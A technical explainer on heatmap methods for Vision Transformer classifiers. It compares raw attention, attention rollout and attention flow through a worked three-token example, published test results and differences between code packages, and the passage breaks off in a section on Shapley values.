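# Explaining Vision Transformers: tracing attention through the layers or measuring each layer's sensitivity

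## Background: patches, attention maps and the residual stream

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence, as a language model processes the words of a sentence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this works without the convolutional layers that image recognition had mostly relied on, if the network first trains on a very large collection of images. A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small neighbourhood, whereas any patch in a ViT can pass information to any other from the first layer on, and this exchange repeats across a dozen or more layers.

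People who use a ViT classifier often want to know which parts of the image led to its prediction. They usually look at a heatmap, which Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, describe as a picture of how much each region of the input contributes to an output. Some methods compute the heatmap by tracing information from the output back through every layer to the patches. The best known is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) first proposed for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Other methods, such as *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024), measure separately in each layer how strongly the prediction reacts to a change in attention, and then combine the layers. Understanding why the two approaches can give different heatmaps for the same prediction requires knowing what a ViT does to its patches.

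### From image to tokens

The standard input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, commonly split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to obtain a vector of fixed length, called a token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, a token also has 768 entries and keeps that length through all 12 layers.

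The network puts a class token (CLS) in front of the 196 patch tokens, and it starts as the same learned vector for every image. After the last layer, the classifier computes a score for each class from CLS alone, so anything in the image that influences the prediction must reach CLS by then. Some ViTs have no class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens works about as well with a suitable learning rate, and Bousselham and colleagues also cover models such as SigLIP, which pool the patch tokens with an extra attention step at the end.

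Before the first layer, the network adds a learned position embedding to every token. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from data. Once the embedding is added, both the token's index in the sequence, which never changes, and a component of its vector, which every layer may alter, encode the patch's place in the image. A heatmap uses the index to place each score, for example by drawing the score of the token at position 57 over patch 57.

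### What one layer does

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the token at each position on its own. Write zₗ₋₁ for the 197 tokens that enter layer l. Dosovitskiy and colleagues define the layer by two equations:

z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

LN is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the entries of each token to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention. One attention head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The token then receives the average of all the values under these weights. With q, k and v for the three sets of vectors and d for the length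 of a query, this reads:

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √d), output of the head = A v

The table A is the attention map. Each row lists the weights for one token, showing how much it draws from every token in the sequence, including itself. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, which makes 144 attention maps per image, each with 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. Researchers who want a single map per layer often average the heads' maps, as Abnar and Zuidema do for simplicity.

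*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a study of how components inside a transformer connect, distinguishes an attention head's query and key matrices, which score pairs of tokens, from its value and output matrices, which transform what the head reads into what it writes. An attention map records only the scores. A token can therefore receive a large weight and still add little, because its value vector is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

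Both layer equations end by adding the input back in: the layer adds the attention output to the token, then adds the MLP output to that sum. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes each position as having its own stream, which attention heads and MLPs read from and add to. Because their contributions are summed, a component can directly influence components many layers later, without help from the layers between. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds its graph of a language model on this property. A ViT has the same additions. This matters for heatmaps because the token at a patch's position carries its earlier content forward even in a layer where it does not attend to itself.

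### Two meanings of "which patches mattered"

Asking which patches mattered can mean two things. The first is how much of the information in the output came from each patch, which is usually called contribution (or attribution) in the literature on explaining neural networks. The second is which patches would change the output if they were altered, which is usually called sensitivity.

The gradient measures sensitivity. For each input number, it gives the rate at which the output would rise or fall if that number changed very slightly. Per-layer sensitivity uses gradients with respect to something inside the network, such as an attention map.

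Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. The first returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and the second returns 10. An investor who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where the next dollar should go. But 105,000 of the final capital came from the first investment and only 10,000 from the second, so the ranking by contribution is the reverse of the ranking by slope.

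The gap can be even wider for curved functions. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) considers the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) when both inputs are zero. The output is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine, yet the slope of the cosine there is 0 and the slope of the sine is 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes a related objection to using gradients to measure contribution. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. The gradient is zero where the function is flat, although the input was responsible for the whole rise. A classifier that is already certain of its answer may well be in such a flat region.

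Multiplying each slope by its input gives an estimate of contribution, and in the investment example this estimate is exact. However, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that the product measures every input against a reference of zero, so inputs close to zero receive little credit whatever their role. This is often acceptable for images, since near-zero pixels tend to be background, but less so for a dark object on a bright background.

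### Why the attention map of one layer is not enough

The simplest heatmap for a ViT is raw attention, the attention map of a single layer, usually the last. One takes the CLS token's row, drops the token's weight on itself, and lays the remaining 196 weights over the image. This takes almost no extra computation, and the result appears at first to show where CLS got its information.

The weights in each layer refer to that layer's tokens, which may differ greatly from the original patches. By the last layer of ViT-Base, the token at position 57 has exchanged information with all other positions in eleven earlier layers, so its vector is a mixture in which patch 57 may be a small part. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image attention reaches, using 128 example images. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to much of the image, while others stayed close to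 their own position. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. A large weight on position 57 in the last layer therefore shows that CLS took a lot from that mixture, but not which patches the mixture came from. The row of weights also omits whatever CLS gathered in earlier layers and carried forward in its residual stream.

Raw attention is no better justified as a measure of sensitivity. An attention weight is a token's share of an average, but how the class score would change if the patch changed depends on the value vectors, the classifier, and every route by which the patch reaches CLS. Raw attention is also not class-specific, so a picture of a dog and a cat gives the same map for either class.

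Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention against both kinds of importance. They trained a six-layer transformer on text, with a CLS token, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed, which they call blank-out. They also measured importance with input gradients. The table gives the average rank correlation between each of these scores and the raw attention of CLS in each layer, over 2,000 test sentences. A correlation of 1 means that the two rank the words identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

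| Raw attention compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Input gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Agreement is best in the first layer, where each token still stands for one word, and drops sharply once the tokens have mixed. In the examples that Abnar and Zuidema show, the weights above the third layer are almost uniform. The partial recovery in the last layer, to 0.46 for gradients, suggests that raw attention has some value there. The exact values should not be carried over to a ViT, because they vary widely between sentences (the standard deviations lie between 0.27 and 0.52) and come from a small text model. But the mixing that Abnar and Zuidema hold responsible for the poor agreement also occurs in ViTs.

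### A network with three tokens

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes the problem exact and can serve as a test case for every other method. It has three tokens: CLS and two patches, P and Q. Each token is a single number instead of a vector, and the inputs are 0 for CLS, 1 for P and 2 for Q. There are two layers with one head each, and no normalization, MLP or value matrix. Each layer replaces the column of tokens z with z + Az, where A is the layer's attention map. Abnar and Zuidema write attention with a residual connection in the same form. The output is the CLS token after layer 2, so only the CLS row of that layer's attention map matters.

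| Token that reads | from CLS | from P | from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P, layer 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Q, layer 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In layer 1, position P starts with 1 and adds 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, which makes 2.8. Position Q goes from 2 to 3.8 in the same way, and CLS goes from 0 to 0.9. In layer 2, CLS keeps its 0.9 and adds 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 3.8 = 2.52, which makes the output 3.42.

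Because the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, we can follow each patch separately. The next table splits the content of every position after layer 1 into the parts that came from patches P and Q, and shows how much of each part reaches the output. The factor for CLS is 1.2 because CLS keeps its own content and attention adds another 0.2 of it.

| Position after layer 1 | Content | from P | from Q | Factor in layer 2 | P in output | Q in output |
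|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| P | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Q | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | | | 1.22 | 2.20 |

Patch P contributes 1.22 to the output and patch Q contributes 2.20, which is 64% of the total. Dividing each contribution by the patch's input gives its sensitivity, 1.22 for P and 1.10 for Q. The two rankings differ, as they did for the two investments. Q contributes more, but a small increase in P would raise the output slightly more than an equal increase in Q.

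These figures assume that the attention weights stay fixed. In a real ViT the weights are computed from the tokens, so blanking out Q would also change the weights, and the output would no longer split neatly into one share per patch. With fixed weights the network is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that for linear models, all five of the contribution methods they compared, including removing one input at a time and multiplying gradient by input, give identical answers. Under this assumption, 1.22 and 2.20 are therefore a fair reference for contribution.

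Raw attention from layer 2 gives P a weight of 0.7 and Q a weight of 0.1, but Q contributes more than P. Most of the error comes from position P, which by layer 2 holds more of patch Q (1.6) than of patch P (1.2), so the heavy weight on that position mainly brings in content from Q. The heatmap also leaves out the content that CLS collected in layer 1, two thirds of which came from Q. Raw attention correctly ranks P first by sensitivity, but by seven to one, while the true slopes differ by about a tenth.

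## Attention rollout: multiplying attention across layers

Raw attention fails in the three-token network mainly because position P holds a mixture of both patches by layer 2. P's weight of 0.7 has to be split between the two patches before it can be drawn on the image. Attention rollout makes this split for every position in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema distinguish "embedding attention", the weights a layer gives to the mixed tokens below it, from "token attention", the weights it gives in effect to the original inputs. A heatmap requires token attention, but the network's attention maps contain only embedding attention.

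At the input, the token at position 57 comes only from patch 57. After that, tokens exchange information only through attention, and the network computes all the attention weights as it makes its prediction. If these weights describe how tokens mix, one can work out what a deep token contains by following the mixing up from the input. Abnar and Zuidema deliberately based attention rollout on attention weights alone, so that it would work for any task and any model with self-attention. They present it as a better tool for visualization and debugging, but warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. The main one is that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly, in the proportions given by the attention weights.

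### The algorithm

In each layer of ViT-Base, rollout first averages the maps of the twelve heads into a single table Āₗ. It then mixes this table in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and so describes a layer in which every token keeps its own content and reads nothing from the others:

Âₗ = 0.5 Āₗ + 0.5 I

Next, it multiplies the tables of all layers, with the first layer on the right and the last on the left:

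R = Â₁₂ Â₁₁ … Â₂ Â₁

Each row of R belongs to one position after the last layer and lists how much that position draws from each of the 197 input tokens. The heatmap uses the CLS row. The first entry in that row is the weight of CLS on its own starting vector. Removing it leaves 196 numbers, which are arranged in the 14 by 14 grid of patches. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) follows these steps for a ViT-B/16, then enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling gives the brightest patch the same colour whether it received 2% or 20% of the total weight, so two heatmaps are hard to compare by eye.

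The factor 0.5 follows from the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write V for the tokens entering a layer and describe the layer as

Vₗ₊₁ = Vₗ + A Vₗ = (A + I) Vₗ

Every row of A and every row of I sums to 1, so the rows of A + I sum to 2. Dividing by 2 makes them sum to 1 again and gives the formula above. The one half therefore comes from normalization, not from measurements of a trained network. It sets the residual share, the fraction of a token that the method treats as carried over unchanged, to 50% in every layer of every model. Later researchers have disputed that figure.

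The derivation also assumes that attention averages the tokens as they are, whereas a real layer normalizes them and turns them into values before averaging, then transforms the result. Rollout leaves out the MLP entirely. The MLP works on each position separately, so it doesn't move information between positions, but it can amplify or suppress what attention has brought to a position, and rollout doesn't account for this.

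Because no entry of Âₗ is negative and each row sums to 1, the same holds for the product R. The rollout scores therefore form a distribution over the tokens, as noted in the documentation for PyHealth, a software library for clinical prediction models. If one accepts the assumptions, a score of 0.02 can be read as a 2% share of the final CLS token. In a ViT, the patch scores add up to less than 1 because the class token's own starting vector also gets a share.

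### A sum over paths

Abnar and Zuidema explain the matrix product by drawing the network as a graph. Each position in each layer is a node, connected to every position in the layer below by an edge whose weight is the corresponding entry of Âₗ. If each weight is the proportion of information that passes along its edge, the proportion that travels along a path is the product of the path's weights. Multiplying the matrices adds up these products over all paths from the output to a patch, which gives the patch's score.

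The three-token network is small enough to list the paths. Mixing its attention maps with the identity matrix gives these tables:

| Token that reads | from CLS | from P | from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| P, layer 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Q, layer 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A path from the output to a patch can pass through any of the three positions between the layers:

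| Position between the layers | Path to patch P | Path to patch Q |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| P | 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 | 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 |
| Q | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Sum | 0.305 | 0.275 |

In ViT-Base, a path from the final CLS token to one patch passes through eleven intermediate positions with 197 options each, which makes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ paths. Rollout can avoid listing them by starting with the CLS row of the last layer and multiplying it by each earlier layer's table in turn. The amount of computation then grows only with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens, which is the complexity Abnar and Zuidema give.

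The product can also be expanded by layers instead of positions. For two layers it equals

Â₂ Â₁ = ¼ (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)

The four terms represent information that stays in the residual stream in both layers, moves by attention only in layer 1, moves by attention only in layer 2, or moves by attention in both. Each term has the same total weight. The twelve layers of a ViT-Base give 4,096 such terms. Whatever the attention weights are, rollout therefore assumes that information moves by attention in six of the twelve layers on average and stays in the residual stream in the other six. About 85% of the total weight falls on terms with four to eight attention steps, and the term that uses attention in every layer gets 1/4,096.

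### What rollout gets right in the three-token network

The next table sets the result beside simpler calculations and the true values, which again assume fixed attention weights.

| Quantity | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Product of the attention maps without the identity matrix | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Attention rollout | 0.305 | 0.275 |
| True sensitivity | 1.22 | 1.10 |
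| True contribution | 1.22 | 2.20 |

Rollout corrects the largest error of raw attention, P's seven-to-one lead. Its two scores are exactly the true sensitivities divided by 4, and the 4 comes from halving once in each layer. The network consists only of attention with a residual connection, as in the derivation of the method, so rollout recovers the exact coefficients with which the two patches enter the output.

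Rollout still ranks P above Q, although Q contributes 64% of the output. Its coefficients measure how many times each patch's content enters the output, but not how large that content is. P starts with the value 1 and Q with the value 2. Multiplying each score by its input gives 0.305 for P and 0.55 for Q, which is the correct split of 36% to 64%. Rollout is meant to trace where the information in the output came from, but here it returns the sensitivities because it uses only the weights and ignores what they multiply. In a real ViT, the correction takes more than one multiplication because tokens are vectors.

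The product without the identity matrix does put Q first, but it does so by describing a different network. It keeps only the last of the four terms, A₂A₁, so it omits the content that CLS collected in layer 1 and kept, and the part of patch P that stayed at position P until CLS read it in layer 2. That network would output 0.22 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.62 instead of 3.42.

### The first tests, on text

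Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on the same small text model as raw attention. The model has eight heads per layer and represents each token with 128 numbers. It predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and is correct 96% of the time. They chose this task because it is clear which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb depends on "key", so attention to "cabinets" is unhelpful. They also tested attention flow, a second method from the same paper, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that can flow between the output and each input. The table gives both methods' average rank correlations for the same 2,000 sentences.

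| Importance measured by | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Input gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Input gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

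In the last layer, raw attention has an agreement of 0.29 with blank-out and 0.46 with gradients, compared with 0.71 and 0.54 for rollout. Rollout's agreement rises with every layer, as expected if the product restores what mixing hides. Rollout also varies less across sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for blank-out in the last layer, compared with 0.39 for raw attention. Flow does about as well as rollout on blank-out and better on gradients. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that rollout's strict proportions add no accuracy, given how much both methods simplify.

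In the first layer, raw attention scores 0.69 and rollout only 0.32. The two differ there only by the identity matrix, which halves the weights that CLS gives to the words and raises its weight on itself, but keeps the words in the same order. A rank correlation over the words alone would therefore be identical for both, so rollout's lower score suggests that the ranking included CLS. If so, rollout's low scores in the first layers have more to do with the residual connection than with a failure to find the right word.

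Individual sentences show a limitation that isn't visible in the averages. In a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", the model correctly matches the verb to "article". Rollout and flow give high weights to both nouns, although "systems" should, if anything, push the model towards the wrong answer. *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, 2021) reports this as a general fault of rollout, which doesn't separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, so relevance accumulates across layers where it should cancel. In another sentence, which the model got wrong, both methods highlight a noun that is not the subject of the verb. Abnar and Zuidema suggest this may explain the error, and changing that noun from plural to singular did flip the model's answer.

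The results are much weaker for a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema also tested the methods on DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Over 100 examples, the last-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This order fits their argument, but all three values are close to zero. They did not report blank-out scores for this model, so it is unclear whether the attention methods failed or the gradients were a poor standard. They also gave BERT two sentences with a hidden pronoun that could refer to either of two people, and checked whether the person with more weight matched the pronoun BERT rated more likely. Rollout matched in one sentence and flow in both.

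These tests are good evidence that multiplying attention across layers works better than reading it from a single layer. They are weaker evidence that the result is accurate, because the high scores come from a small model trained for one task in which one or two words determine the answer. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, shows rollout and another method side by side for a text model that classifies sentiment. The page warns that both give only a very limited form of explanation and that even the best methods often disagree.

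### How the method reached images

Rollout was applied to images within months. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the ViT in October 2020, they used rollout to trace attention from the output token back to the image in ViT-L/16, a larger model with 24 layers. They concluded from the resulting pictures that the model attends to the regions that matter for the classification, but they didn't test the pictures against any other measure of importance. They briefly describe averaging the heads and multiplying the layers but don't mention adding the identity matrix, so it is unclear whether the pictures account for the residual connection. In the three-token network, leaving out the identity matrix changes 0.305 and 0.275 to 0.22 and 0.70.

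Many later users got the method from code rather than from either paper. One early source is the GitHub repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, created on 29 December 2020 according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (*Explainability for Vision Transformers*). Its documentation recommends that rollout take the minimum or maximum over heads instead of the average, and set the weakest attention weights in each layer to zero to remove noise. The author says that the minimum, or the maximum combined with zeroing the weakest weights, appears to work better in practice, and supports this with example images.

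Several packages have adopted one or both changes, so "attention rollout" can refer to different calculations. InterpretDL, whose code is adapted from Abnar and Zuidema's, uses the original method but lets users start the multiplication at a later layer. A Hugging Face demonstration for the timm library's image models follows the GitHub version, as do the default settings in Orobix's *vit explainability* and PnPXAI's *AttentionRollout*.

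| Code | Default for combining heads | Weights discarded by default |
|---|---|---|
| InterpretDL | average | none |
| PyHealth | average (only option) | none |
| Hugging Face demonstration | average | lowest 90% |
| Orobix | average | lowest 90% |
| PnPXAI | minimum | lowest 90% |

How the heads are combined can change the result considerably. Suppose that, for one token, one head gives P a weight of 0.8 and Q 0.2, while another gives all its weight to Q. The average is 0.4 for P and 0.6 for Q. The maximum is 0.8 and 1, so any patch that at least one head attends to will show up. The minimum is 0 and 0.2, which removes P even though one head gives it most of its weight. The weakness of averaging is that a head with no influence on the prediction counts as much as any other. *GMAR* (2025) notes that not all heads are equally meaningful and uses gradients to weight them before the rollout.

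Both changes also alter the residual share, an effect the documentation does not mention. In the example, the maxima add up to 1.8. Adding the identity matrix and rescaling the row to sum to 1 leaves the token with 1/2.8 of itself, or 36%. With the minimum, it keeps 1/1.2, or 83%. Discarding weights, like taking the minimum, raises the residual share. Removing 90% of the 38,809 weights in a layer of ViT-Base leaves 3,881, an average of about 20 per token, and rescaling shifts part of the removed weight to the residual connection. The cleaner heatmaps that users report may therefore come as much from a larger residual share as from the removal of noise.

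Some code departs from the formula, apparently by accident. The Hugging Face demonstration divides each column of the table by a row sum, whereas the formula divides each row by its own sum. This makes no difference for plain rollout, where every row sums to 1, but it changes the result once the code has discarded 90% of the weights. PnPXAI multiplies each new layer on the right, while the other packages multiply it on the left. If its list of maps runs from the first layer to the last, the product comes out in reverse order. For the three-token network, this reversed product would depend on what P and Q attend to in layer 2, which cannot affect the output.

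To examine a single head, Abnar and Zuidema merge the heads in all lower layers, compute the rollout up to that point, and multiply it by that head's attention map. The result shows which input patches the head attends to indirectly. Multiplying the maps of head 3 through all the layers would be wrong, because every layer merges the outputs of its heads, and head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next.

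### Current uses, and one map for every class

Rollout remains popular because it has few requirements. It takes one forward pass, the ordinary run of the network that produces the prediction, and needs no gradients, extra training, altered copies of the image or choice of class. One small drawback is that fast implementations of attention never store the maps, so the timm demonstration has to switch off those implementations first.

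Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained classifiers to sort maps of defective chips on semiconductor wafers into nine patterns, and used rollout to explain a small ViT with 12 layers and 256 patches. They preferred rollout to a newer class-specific method because rollout uses the matrices that route information through the network, whereas gradient methods reconstruct importance indirectly. They concede that the network itself never averages its heads or multiplies its attention maps. They could not use rollout for the Swin Transformer, an image classifier that has no class token and restricts attention to small windows, so its maps do not define a route from every patch to the output.

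Knights used rollout to train a model rather than just inspect it. He wanted a ViT-B/16 to attend to images more as people do, and chose rollout over single-layer maps because it follows attention through the residual connections of the whole network. Every step of rollout is differentiable, so training can adjust the attention weights to bring the rollout map closer to a map of where people looked. A second training objective kept the final CLS token close to that of the original model. The new maps matched human viewing better on all five of his measures, and classification accuracy stayed the same.

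The difference in attention between living things and other objects rose modestly, from 0.021 to 0.029, compared with 0.077 in people. Knights takes the result to mean that a ViT can change where it attends without changing what it has learned. Because the training held the final CLS token nearly constant, the result could equally well mean that a rollout map can change without much change in what the classifier receives. The maps are also very diffuse. Their entropy, a measure of how widely the weight spreads, averages 15.42 bits for the original model, close to the 15.61 bits of a perfectly even map of 224 by 224 pixels. This is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 87% of the image, compared with 65% for the human maps.

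Rollout doesn't require choosing a class, but like raw attention, it gives the same map for every class. It uses only the attention maps, which the network computes before the classifier turns the final CLS token into scores. PyHealth's rollout function accepts a target class so that it can stand in for other methods, but it ignores that class. Suppose the three-token network had two classes, one whose score equals the output and one whose score is the output with its sign reversed. Every increase in P or Q would then raise the first class's score and lower the second's, yet rollout would give 0.305 and 0.275 for both classes.

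How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Jia and colleagues ask which pixels the model relies on for its own prediction, and a map of everything that reached CLS can be a reasonable answer when an image shows one thing. Someone who wants to know why the model preferred one class to another needs a map that also accounts for the classifier. The GitHub repository has a second version of rollout for this, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score and keeps only the positive results, but it loses the advantage of working without gradients. Barekatain and Glocker (2025) used a gradient version of rollout to compare several kinds of transformer in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*.

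## Attention flow: treating attention as limited capacity

Rollout treats an attention weight as the exact proportion of content that passes. Attention flow makes the weaker assumption that the weight is an upper limit, so with a weight of 0.35, at most 0.35 can pass. An algorithm then looks for the largest total amount that can pass within all these limits together.

### Capacity, conservation and maximum flow

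A flow network is a graph of one-way edges, like a system of pipes. Each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry. Flow enters the network at one node, the source, and leaves at another, the sink. At every other node, the amount that leaves must equal the amount that arrives, a rule called conservation. The maximum flow is the largest total that can get from source to sink within these constraints.

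Abnar and Zuidema use the same graph as for rollout, with the entries of the mixed attention maps Âₗ as edge capacities. To explain a ViT's prediction, each input patch is scored by the maximum flow from the final CLS token (the source) to that patch (the sink). Each patch requires a separate calculation.

A path can carry no more than its lowest-capacity edge, so flow uses the minimum of the weights along a path, whereas rollout uses their product. Paths that use the same edge must also share its capacity. Suppose two paths to a patch both begin with an edge of capacity 0.2 and continue over separate edges of 0.15 each. Either path alone could carry 0.15, but together they can carry only 0.2, not 0.3. Flow therefore can't be computed by adding up the paths, as rollout can.

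### The three-token network

With only two layers, the paths from the output to a given input share no edges, so here the minima do add up:

| Position between the layers | Path to patch P | Path to patch Q | Path to CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | min(0.6, 0.15) = 0.15 | min(0.6, 0.15) = 0.15 | min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6 |
| P | min(0.35, 0.6) = 0.35 | min(0.35, 0.4) = 0.35 | none |
| Q | min(0.05, 0.1) = 0.05 | min(0.05, 0.9) = 0.05 | none |
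| Maximum flow | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Attention flow gives P and Q the same score, although Q contributes 64% of the output and P has a slightly higher sensitivity. They tie because the layer 2 weights limit the flow through positions P and Q. Position Q has an attention weight of 0.9 on patch Q and 0.1 on patch P, but CLS has a weight of only 0.05 on position Q. Either edge can carry that much flow, so the difference between them has no effect. Rollout's small lead for P depends on these differences.

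The three scores add up to 1.7 because each is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available. Rollout's proportions always form a valid flow, since no edge carries more than its weight. A patch's flow score is therefore at least as high as its rollout score, and the flow scores of all inputs add up to at least 1.

Abnar and Zuidema remark that flow spreads its weight over the most attended tokens without distinguishing sharply among them. This effect can be extreme in a deep network. If every token in ViT-Base attended equally to all 197 tokens, every patch would have a flow of exactly 1, whereas rollout would give each about 0.005. Equal scores are correct in this case, but 1 is also the highest possible score, because no more than 1 can leave the final CLS token. Layer 1 sets another fixed limit, since a patch's flow can't exceed 0.5 plus half of the total attention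 the patch receives there. If attention is diffuse and the layers in between have spare capacity, these two limits may determine the score, and many patches would then tie at or near 1 whatever the attention in later layers. This may be why flow's agreement with blank-out stopped rising after layer 3 in the 2020 tests.

### The cost, and the lack of tests on images

Abnar and Zuidema bound the running time of attention flow by O(d²n⁴), where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For 12 layers and 197 tokens, d²n⁴ is about 2 × 10¹¹. Their bound for rollout, O(dn²), matches carrying only the CLS row through the layers, which takes about 5 × 10⁵ multiplications. Their formula multiplies the full matrices, which takes n³ multiplications per product by the ordinary method, or about 8 × 10⁷ for all eleven products.

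The paper doesn't specify whether its bound for flow covers one patch or all of them, but standard algorithms suggest one. The documentation of JGraphT, a library of graph algorithms, bounds the push-relabel algorithm by the cube of the number of nodes, for one source and one sink. ViT-Base has 13 × 197 = 2,561 nodes, so one patch takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ steps, which is within the paper's bound. All 196 patches take 3.3 × 10¹² steps, about 15 times the bound. For Dinic's algorithm, JGraphT gives the square of the number of nodes times the number of edges, or 3 × 10¹² steps, which exceeds the bound even for a single patch.

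These are worst cases, and measured times are more encouraging, at least for short texts. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer for a short sentence in GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) reports 2.3 seconds for flow and 0.15 seconds for rollout on a sentence of ten words. A ViT's 197 tokens give a graph with roughly 200 times as many edges as the ten-word sentence. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking large graphs by skipping or averaging layers, or by grouping tokens, which in a ViT would make the heatmap coarser.

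Most comparisons leave out attention flow because it is slow to compute. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, tested explanation methods on ViTs but omitted flow because it was much slower than rollout. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by manipulating attention, rules it out for large language models for the same reason. Karim and Wildes report that researchers extended both rollout and flow to vision models, but Bousselham and colleagues note that flow has had no extensive evaluation on vision tasks, so the case for it rests on text models and theory. InFlow, from *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, outperformed six other methods on ImageNet, but it builds on transition matrices and patch embeddings, so its results are not evidence for maximum flow.

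### Are attention flows Shapley values?

The main theoretical argument comes from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint effort among players who contributed unequally. A payoff function v assigns an amount to every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. The players then join one at a time, and one records how much the payoff rises when player i joins. The average of this rise over all n! orders of joining is the player's Shapley value:

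φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

The values add up to the payoff of the full group. A player who never changes the payoff gets a value of zero, and two players who always add the same amount get the same value. If an explanation method had these properties with respect to a classifier's score, that would be a strong reason to trust it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game in which the players are the tokens of one layer, such as the input, and the payoff is the total flow that can pass through a coalition. They claim that each token's flow is its Shapley value. In their proof, they compute the flow once, for the whole graph, and assume that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

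Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. This happens in the three-token network. The table gives the maximum flow from the output when only certain inputs may receive it.

| Inputs allowed | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| P | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.55 |
| CLS | 0.6 |
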